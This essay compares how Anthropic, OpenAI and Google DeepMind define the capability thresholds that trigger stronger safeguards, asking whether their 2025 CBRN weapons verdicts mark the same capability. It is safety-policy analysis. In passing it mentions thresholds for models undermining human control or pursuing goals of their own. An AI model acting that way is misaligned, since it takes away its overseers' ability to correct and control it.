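# Whether ASL-3, OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the same capability

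## The three scales and the verdicts of 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that bases a model's protections on what the model can do. Each company defines dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, or the company cannot tell whether it does, the model needs stronger protections before release.

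Between May and August 2025, all three companies reached that point with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code for the user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had classed as High for biological risk. Google DeepMind could not rule out that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a "critical capability level" (CCL).

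### Why developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate questions and add to computing costs, and Anthropic expects its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Such safeguards do little good on a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore calls for protections in proportion to risk, raised as a model's abilities rise. Setting the trigger for stronger protections in advance also makes it a public commitment, which outsiders can compare with what the company later does.

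OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, attributes the safety of the company's models up to then, in the areas it tracks, to their limited capabilities, which made them safe to deploy even without safeguards. Once a model passes a threshold, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards instead. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's safeguards first became "load-bearing" with the launch of ChatGPT agent.

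Developers set thresholds by working backwards from harm. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each company has decided for itself how much risk of such harm to tolerate. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks and noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

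A *capability threshold* is a written description of what a model must be able to do before stronger protections apply. A *safeguard standard* describes those protections. A *verdict* is the developer's published decision that a model has reached a threshold, may have reached it, or has not.

High and the CCLs are capability thresholds, while ASL-3 is a safeguard standard. Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards until October 2024, but its 2025 policy calls the capability threshold CBRN-3 and the safeguards it triggers ASL-3. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between CBRN-3, High in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift 1".

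The protections are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with the model through the company's service, and include training the model to refuse, filtering, monitoring and closing accounts. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the deployment safeguards. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN content. It also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls.

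The verdicts describe the model without its deployment safeguards. Anthropic tests versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, OpenAI uses a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and Google DeepMind ran its CBRN tests of Deep Think without the mitigations it later added. A High or ASL-3 verdict therefore doesn't measure what a member of the public can get from the released product.

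### Uplift and baseline, ruling out and ruling in

Most of the weapons thresholds depend on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with some other set of tools, called the *baseline*.

Suppose a guild of piano tuners wants to know whether a chatbot can significantly help beginners tune a piano. It gives 300 beginners a weekend and an out-of-tune piano each. A hundred work from a library book, and 10 succeed. Another hundred can search the web, and 30 succeed. The last hundred have the chatbot as well as the web, and 45 succeed. The chatbot's uplift is 15 successes per hundred over the web and 35 over the library book. If the guild has defined "significantly" as at least 25 extra successes per hundred, the same chatbot misses the threshold when compared with the web and meets it when compared with the book.

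The three frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, and Google DeepMind with working without generative AI.

A trial with 300 pianos is slow, so the guild would probably begin with a written exam. If the chatbot gets basic facts about strings and tuning pins wrong, it is unlikely to help anyone much, and the guild can *rule out* that it has crossed the threshold. A chatbot that passes could still fail to guide an untrained person in using a tuning lever, so to *rule in* the ability, the guild needs something closer to the trial. If the guild applies its rules for powerful chatbots after the chatbot passes the exam but before anyone has run the trial, it has made a *precautionary designation*, which means it treats the chatbot as having crossed the threshold without having established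 that it has.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold before keeping it under the ordinary ASL-2 standard. If the company cannot show this, it acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period in which it cannot rule the risk out to its own satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to the threshold. When Claude Opus 4 became the first such case, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the principle in *Claude 4 You*, writing that "what matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in."

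### The frameworks in force in mid-2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company released Claude Opus 4. It has two thresholds for CBRN weapons. CBRN-3 covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds and requires both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3. CBRN-4 covers help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic expected it to require an ASL-4 standard, which the company had not yet written. There is no CBRN-1 or CBRN-2, because the numbering follows the safeguards. Two further thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, cover the automation of AI research, but their numbering does not follow the safeguards. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, for which Anthropic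 promised only "ongoing assessment".

This policy requires Anthropic to fully assess a model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. A model counts as notably more capable if its performance on risk-relevant tests has improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of better prompting, tooling and fine-tuning have accumulated. In the assessment, Anthropic has to argue that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold even after outsiders have improved it with widely accessible techniques. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and before deployment they share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

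OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels in each of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new one. High requires safeguards before deployment, while Critical requires them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from an earlier version, saying they had played no operational part, so a model below High now has no grade. The framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons under "Research Categories", which have no thresholds, so a High rating can cover only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN.

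OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model). OpenAI's framework describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, so a test score alone does not settle it. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the committee's recommendations.

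Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, of 4 February 2025, contains seven critical capability levels (CCLs). There is one for CBRN and two each for cyberattacks, machine-learning research and "instrumental reasoning", the abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Because there is only one CBRN level, a model that far exceeded it would get the same label as one that had just reached it.

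Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* below the CCLs on its early warning tests. A model that crosses one might reach the CCL before the next round of testing, so the company assesses how close it is and draws up a response. For a model at the CBRN level, it recommends security matching the second of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, because the low-resourced actors it has in mind are unlikely to be able to steal model weights. Before general release, a governance body in the company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If the evidence still doesn't settle whether the model has reached the CCL, the company designates it "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that this designation includes a safety margin for the limits of the tests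 and threat models, and that it leads to mitigations.

Two of the three frameworks have changed substantially since. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 in September 2025, in time for its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro that November, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, according to the chronology in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic (2026) describes its version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

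### The verdicts

Developers publish their verdicts in a system card, which reports a model's safety tests and which Google calls a model card. The dates and results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

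| Date | Model | Developer | Framework | CBRN verdict | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | ASL-3 as a precaution; CBRN-3 neither established nor ruled out; need for ASL-4 ruled out | No threshold to judge against |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | ASL-2; need for ASL-3 ruled out | No threshold to judge against |
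| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" | Below High |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out; extra mitigations as a precaution (in November 2025: CCL not reached) | Alert threshold met for one CCL; neither CCL reached |
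| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking) | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" | Not designated High |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Alert threshold not reached; CCL not reached | Alert threshold met; CCL not reached |

The CBRN verdicts on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 sound alike. In each case, the company said that its model might be able to help people without specialist skills make progress towards a weapon of mass destruction, and that it would apply the stronger safeguards even though it was not sure. Do these verdicts describe the same ability? For example, would OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have rated Claude Opus 4 as High in the summer of 2025, and would Google DeepMind have placed it at the alert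 threshold, at the CCL, or below both?

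## Three answers to whether the verdicts are equivalent

If CBRN-3, High and CBRN uplift 1 are the same threshold under three names, OpenAI would have rated Claude Opus 4 as High, and Google DeepMind could not have ruled out that the model had reached the CCL. If the companies use similar words but measure different things, OpenAI or Google DeepMind might have decided otherwise. It may also be impossible to tell from the published verdicts, because a company can designate a model as a precaution without establishing what the model can do.

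These answers overlap. Someone can believe that the thresholds coincide and still doubt that the models released under them were equally capable.

### One threshold under three names

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, treats the decisions of 2025 as a single development in which several major developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. It does not argue that the thresholds are equal.

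The thresholds are worded similarly enough to suggest that they mark the same capability. OpenAI counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice, and Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds". Google DeepMind's "low-resourced actor" describes a person's means rather than training, but all three companies describe someone who could not make such a weapon alone and might be able to with the model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) find that the frameworks of several developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share three elements: a user who is not an expert, help from the model that makes it reliably possible to produce and deploy a weapon, and expert-level instruction from the model that makes a material difference.

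The companies also borrowed from each other. Anthropic hoped its policy would serve as "a prototype for other companies". OpenAI acknowledges that the internal Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports behind its decisions parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind cites both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in its first footnote, along with work by METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic chose which capabilities to prioritise partly through conversations at the Forum, and planned to give the Forum a confidential list of the specific CBRN abilities that would call for stronger safeguards.

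Most of what OpenAI credits to others is procedure, though, and two companies can use the same kind of report while defining a dangerous model differently. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) has a similar problem. It finds a "strong industry-wide consensus" that CBRN threats belong at the highest level of risk, and pairs "Critical" at OpenAI and Meta with "AI Safety Level 4" at Anthropic. But companies can agree on the worst risk without agreeing on where to set the lower thresholds, which were the ones at issue in 2025.

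Another argument for equivalence is that all three companies announced within about ten weeks that they could not rule out the same kind of danger. If their thresholds were far apart, companies with models of similar strength should have reached them at different times. This argument depends on the models being similar in biology, which the dates alone cannot establish. Some of the clustering also comes from release schedules, since each company publishes its verdict when it launches a model, and all three launched strong models that summer.

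### Similar words, different measurements

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, also supply much of the case against equivalence. They write that CBRN evaluations differ in how they define a non-expert, which threats they include, what baseline they use, how they score the results and what result counts as crossing the threshold. A change in any one of these can change the verdict. For example, the piano tuners' chatbot met the guild's threshold when the baseline was the library book but not when it was the web.

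Amazon and Anthropic define a non-expert differently. For the biology part of its study, Amazon accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background. A biology graduate therefore seems to fit Anthropic's description but has too much training for Amazon's.

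The levels can't be matched by name either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, including Microsoft's, which also has a level called High for CBRN weapons. A model reaches that level if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor. OpenAI's novice, who has a basic relevant technical background, could count as medium-skilled or low-skilled. METR found common elements across the policies but described each policy as "unique".

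Outsiders also cannot see everything the companies measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers report chemical and biological test results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive. STREAM is a reporting standard for such tests, and Gupta and colleagues cite its finding that no single model report met its criteria. Anthropic keeps its list of worrying CBRN abilities confidential and says it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It adds that the comparison with its 2023 baseline "is hard to make in practice".

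*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. If outsiders cannot predict a company's verdict on its own model, they have little basis for predicting its verdict on a competitor's. The scores apply only to what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ.

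None of this proves that the companies would have disagreed about a particular model. Two different thresholds can give the same result if a new generation of models passes both at once. If that happened in the summer of 2025, the differences in measurement did not affect the results then, but they would matter for a model that fell between the thresholds.

### Precaution without a stated level

When Anthropic applies ASL-3 because it cannot rule out that a model has reached the CBRN-3 threshold, outsiders cannot tell from that decision how capable the model is.

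Suppose two guilds of piano tuners each have a chatbot. In a proper trial, one chatbot would add 5 successes per hundred beginners and the other would add 40. Both chatbots pass the written exam, and neither guild has run the trial yet. Both guilds announce that they cannot rule out a significant effect, although one chatbot is eight times as helpful as the other.

OpenAI's staff were open about this uncertainty when they launched ChatGPT agent. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of the company's technical staff, who wrote that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. He thought that releasing it without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". His colleague Keren Gu said the company had no definitive evidence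 of such an ability and had activated the safeguards anyway. Writing for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Teran commended OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

Anthropic called its decision on Claude Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later found the model to be below the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was the likely outcome. Google DeepMind lowered its August verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in November, after issuing a new version of its framework. Even confirming that a model had reached a CCL would leave some doubt about the danger. In the framework that applied in August, Google DeepMind said that it had set its CCLs conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would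 translate into real-world harm.

Still, a precautionary designation gives some information about the model. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for all its earlier models, and it did so for Claude Sonnet 4 at the same launch, so Claude Opus 4 must have looked more capable in some relevant way. Barak, despite his caution, called the risk "very real". In the same article, Nolan quoted him as saying that ChatGPT agent without mitigations could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert".

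The designation depends on the company's caution and the quality of its tests as well as the model's ability. Even if two companies have identical models, the one with crude tests will sooner be unable to rule out that its model has reached a threshold than the one with precise tests.

### How one company's verdict can affect another's safeguards

OpenAI's framework lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. This clause concerns "marginal risk", the risk a model adds when other dangerous models already exist. The reasoning is that attackers could use the other model, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm.

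To make this adjustment, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a system, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim. Even when no adjustment is at issue, the Safety Advisory Group considers any models from other developers that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, and the public evidence about how those developers protect them, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

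To use the clause, OpenAI has to place a competitor's model on its own scale. If the three thresholds are the same, an established finding that a model had crossed CBRN-3 would be good evidence that the model was High. If the companies measure different things, OpenAI would need to test the model itself, probably without access to a version that rarely refuses. A precautionary designation would be even weaker evidence, because the other company would not have established that the model had the capability. OpenAI raised its safeguards for ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence, but it has promised rigorous confirmation before lowering safeguards in response to a competitor.

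The clause would probably matter most when developers disagree. A company that thinks its model has reached a dangerous threshold is supposed to add safeguards under its own framework. A High-capability model with weak safeguards is therefore more likely to come from a company that has no such framework or that judged its model to be below the threshold. In the second case, OpenAI would have to conclude that the model was High on OpenAI's scale despite the developer's verdict.

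Anthropic similarly said in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise in that footnote to stay more protective than the other developer.

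Google DeepMind's version 2.0 was more open-ended. The company said its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It also said it might change the recommended security level if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" when it announced that version, because one company's protections do much less for society if others do not apply them.

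Both companies kept a role for such comparisons in later versions. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind can consider whether another company's public model is "at the same CCL" with less effective mitigations. Other companies do not publish verdicts on Google's scale, so Google DeepMind would have to make that judgement itself. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind repeated the underlying argument that if similarly capable models have few mitigations, releasing another one probably adds little risk.

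In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must now discuss how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report.

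Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Mistakenly believing that the verdicts are equivalent would add to that danger, because a company might lower its safeguards when a competitor's model had a matching label, even though its own model was much more capable.

### Where the answers part

Six issues separate the three answers:

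- The definitions differ in the people, baselines and weapons they cover. Anyone who believes in a single threshold has to show that these differences are too small to change the verdict on a real model.
- The burden of proof also differs, since Anthropic had to rule the threshold out while OpenAI weighs all the evidence. Two companies with identical thresholds and test results could therefore reach opposite verdicts.
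- Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reworded their CBRN thresholds since the summer of 2025. If the new wording would change the verdict on an old model, a comparison of the 2025 verdicts no longer applies to the current scales. If it would not, small differences between the companies' texts may matter less than they seem to.
- OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use High and the CCLs for cyberattacks, where Anthropic had no threshold in 2025. If the labels stood for the same degree of danger in every field, the cyber verdicts should match as well. A mismatch would count against that broad claim, though the CBRN thresholds might still coincide.
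- The companies do not cover the same risks. OpenAI has no High threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, for example, so matching labels can rest on different sets of tests.
- Trials that give similar groups of people different developers' models, and score everyone in the same way, would provide the most direct evidence. Such trials are expensive, and legal and ethical limits constrain them. If models with matching verdicts gave people very different amounts of help, the verdicts could not describe the same capability. Similar results would show that the models were alike, but the companies might still have drawn their thresholds in different places.

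## The CBRN thresholds compared clause by clause

In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum described an "emerging consensus" among AI companies and biosafety specialists that a model becomes dangerous in biology when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need to create a biological threat. CBRN-3, High and CBRN uplift 1 all fit that description, but so would many other thresholds, because each company still has to decide what the attacker starts with and how large a reduction counts as meaningful.

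The table below splits the three definitions into clauses. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Google DeepMind's baseline comes from a footnote in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

| Clause | CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | High (OpenAI) | CBRN uplift 1 (Google DeepMind) |
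|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "novice" actors: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "a low-resourced actor" |
| Money and time | Funding and up to one year | Not stated | Low resources; time not stated |
| Baseline | "2023-level online resources" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | "not using generative AI systems" |
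| Degree of help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them" to succeed | "significantly assist", giving "a substantial increase in ability" |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy"; in the appendix, "obtaining, producing, or deploying" | "create" | Cause the event, with help on "dual-use scientific protocols" |
| Weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "known biological or chemical threats" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
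| Harm | No scale stated | No scale in the threshold itself | "a mass casualty event" |

### Skill and money

Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person, and the main difference is that OpenAI requires the person's technical background to be "relevant". A programmer with a computer science degree fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, but OpenAI might not consider her training relevant to biology or chemistry. A model that could guide a biology graduate but not a programmer would meet this part of OpenAI's threshold more clearly than Anthropic's. In practice the difference is probably small, because biology graduates fit both descriptions and either company could recruit them for its tests.

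Google DeepMind's "low-resourced actor" seems to mean someone who lacks expertise, though read literally the term could include an expert virologist without money. The company's Deep Think model card lists as a limitation that some of the model's errors took expert knowledge to spot, which would hardly matter to a virologist. On skill, then, the three companies differ mostly in wording.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ more on money. Anthropic assumes that attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise to start with. A model that can guide someone through a process requiring an expensive laboratory might meet CBRN-3 but fall short of CBRN uplift 1, because Anthropic's attacker could pay for the laboratory and Google DeepMind's could not. Neither company names a sum. In their own trial, Gupta and colleagues gave the imaginary attacker $7,500 in the chemical, biological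 and radiological scenarios and $75,000 in the nuclear one.

### The baseline

Some invented numbers can help compare the companies' baselines. Of novices attempting a dangerous project, 2% would succeed with the tools of 2021, 3% with today's web, 5% with today's web and older chatbots, and 6% with the newest model added.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Success without the new model | Success with it | Ratio | Extra successes per hundred |
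|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 |
| Today's web, no chatbots | 3% | 6% | 2 | 3 |
| Today's web and older chatbots | 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 1 |

OpenAI's baseline corresponds to the first row and Google DeepMind's to the second. If both companies required success to rise at least two and a half times, the model would be High at OpenAI and below the CCL at Google DeepMind. The new model adds very little over the baseline in the third row, which is close to Meta's. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta includes existing AI in its baseline along with textbooks and the internet.

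Anthropic's baseline is harder to determine because it does not specify whether "online resources" includes ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were both online in 2023. If the chatbots are excluded, the baseline in this example would lie between 2% and 3%, and the uplift between two and three times. Including them would make the uplift smaller. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it wants to measure risk relative to 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models create, which fits better with excluding the chatbots.

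A baseline that includes older chatbots also rises with every release. If each new generation raised the success rate to 1.2 times that of the one before, six generations would triple it (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), yet no single model would show an uplift above 1.2. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by fixing the baseline to a particular year. Google DeepMind avoids most of it by excluding generative AI from the baseline, although the rest of the web can still improve. If the success rate with the web alone rose from 3% to 4%, and the rate with the model stayed at 6%, the model's uplift would fall from 2 to 1.5.

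Testers cannot give participants the internet as it was in 2021, however. Google DeepMind asked its expert red-teamers to estimate the model's uplift over web searches, and Gupta and colleagues gave their control group an ordinary search engine. A company with an older baseline can run the same kind of test, but it has to estimate how much worse the control group would have done with older tools. In the invented example, the company's trial would show a doubling, and the company would have to infer the tripling. The companies' measurements may therefore be more alike than their definitions, with the difference in baseline affecting how the results are interpreted.

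### How much help is enough

"Significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" are close to interchangeable, and no test could distinguish them. None of the three companies attaches a figure to its CBRN threshold, although all of them use numbers elsewhere in the same frameworks. Anthropic defines its upper threshold for AI research as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute in one year. OpenAI refers to a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Google DeepMind gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example.

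OpenAI's word "enables" could matter more, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe an increase in what the attacker can do, while OpenAI describes assistance that enables a novice to create the threat. On a strict reading, a model that raised novices' success rate from 2% to 6% would not be High, because 94% would still fail.

OpenAI's rule for choosing which risks to track supports the strict reading. The company tracks a risk only if the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. But OpenAI also describes the danger at High as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and a rise from 2% to 6% could produce that if enough people tried.

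A company also has to choose whether to measure uplift as a ratio or a difference. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and the score rises by at least a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The result has to hold both for people who use the model to write a plan from scratch and for those who use it to improve an earlier one. The invented model, which doubles the success rate from 3% to 6%, would miss this standard by seven points. The doubling matters to someone worried about how often attacks succeed, but less to someone asking whether a typical novice has become capable, because almost all novices would still fail.

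### Making a weapon, using it and causing mass casualties

Anthropic has two versions of CBRN-3. In the main text of the policy, the model helps people to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. In the appendix, it helps them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. A model that helps only with production meets the second version but arguably not the first. Anthropic also uses both versions in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, with "or" in a footnote defining the threshold and "and" in the discussion of it.

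The looser version, in the appendix, probably governs, because Anthropic describes the thresholds in the policy's main text as summaries and refers readers to the appendix for the full definitions. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company acts on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive.

The measured effect of a model can depend heavily on whether a threshold counts help with any stage of a project or requires the whole project. Suppose an unaided novice has a 10% chance of completing the first of two stages and, independently, a 10% chance of completing the second, so a 1% chance of completing both. A model that raises the first chance to 50% and leaves the second alone adds 40 successes per hundred attempts at the first stage, but only 4 per hundred at the whole project. Both success rates rise fivefold, so the difference appears only if a company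 looks at extra successes rather than ratios.

OpenAI's threshold stops at creating the threat, so a model could qualify as High without helping anyone use what they made. The company's tests go further and cover five stages, from ideation to release.

Google DeepMind's definition requires the help to result in a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys" but did not consistently or completely get people through all the key bottlenecks. That finding left open whether the model met Google DeepMind's threshold, but it could be enough to meet Anthropic's, because of the "or" in Anthropic's definition, if the help with one stage was significant.

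Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, have similar ideas about how an attack would unfold. After consulting experts, Anthropic concluded that most of the risk comes from help with long processes that require repeated interactions and often contain at least one bottleneck. Google DeepMind also looked for the bottleneck steps and expected an attacker to need many interactions to make substantial progress. If both companies judge a model by whether it gets people past the bottlenecks, the difference between "and" and "or" may matter less in practice than on paper.

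The word "known" in OpenAI's definition probably doesn't change which models reach High, because a model that could guide a novice to a novel weapon could almost certainly guide the same novice to a known one. OpenAI reserves novel threats for Critical, which covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous one. Anthropic likewise mentions novel weapons design only at CBRN-4.

OpenAI's High threshold leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which could change a verdict. The unreleased model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. That uplift could count towards CBRN-3 or CBRN uplift 1 but not towards High. The omission matters less for the 2025 verdicts because biology was prominent in all three companies' work. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats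 potentially more severe.

The thresholds also differ in the scale of harm they specify. OpenAI's refers to a "known biological or chemical threat", which might injure only a handful of people. Its framework is about harm to thousands of people, so the company presumably has large attacks in mind, but the threshold doesn't include that condition. Google DeepMind's threshold does specify mass casualties, without giving a number. Gupta and colleagues set their threshold at 100 casualties, far below the thousands in OpenAI's framework.

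Their results for chemical weapons depended on the outcome chosen, because plans written with the model's help failed a test based on deployment but passed one based on mass casualties. Experts estimated each plan's chance of success, and Gupta and colleagues compared the averages with the record of real plots. On average, experts gave the plans an 11% chance of delivering a weapon, well below the 55% of past chemical plots that ended in an agent's use. They also gave the plans an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, well above the 3% of past plots that did so.

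### Attempts to map the frameworks onto common criteria

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues compare the frameworks of Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. For each document, they mark seven criteria as explicit, partial or absent. The criteria include a non-expert actor, material uplift, reliable success, and coverage of both production and deployment.

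This comparison weakens their claim that the frameworks share a requirement for reliable help. They find an explicit reliability criterion for CBRN weapons only in Amazon's framework, not in OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Those three companies therefore left open how often the help has to work, which is the quantity the invented success rates described.

Two of the entries are also questionable guides to the mid-2025 thresholds. Gupta and colleagues say OpenAI explicitly covers production and deployment, citing the five stages from ideation to release. But those stages appear in the framework's description of OpenAI's tests, and the threshold itself mentions only creating a threat. For Google DeepMind, they quote the phrase "medium resourced", which is not in the 2025 definition of CBRN uplift 1 and seems to come from a later version. Mixing thresholds with tests, or text from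 different years, will make the frameworks look more alike or more different than they were.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on how well each company defines its thresholds, not on whether the thresholds match. For thresholds described in words, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored 25% because most of its risk areas have only one level. For thresholds with numbers, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. They give "meaningful uplift" as an example of vague wording, with no explanation of what counts as meaningful.

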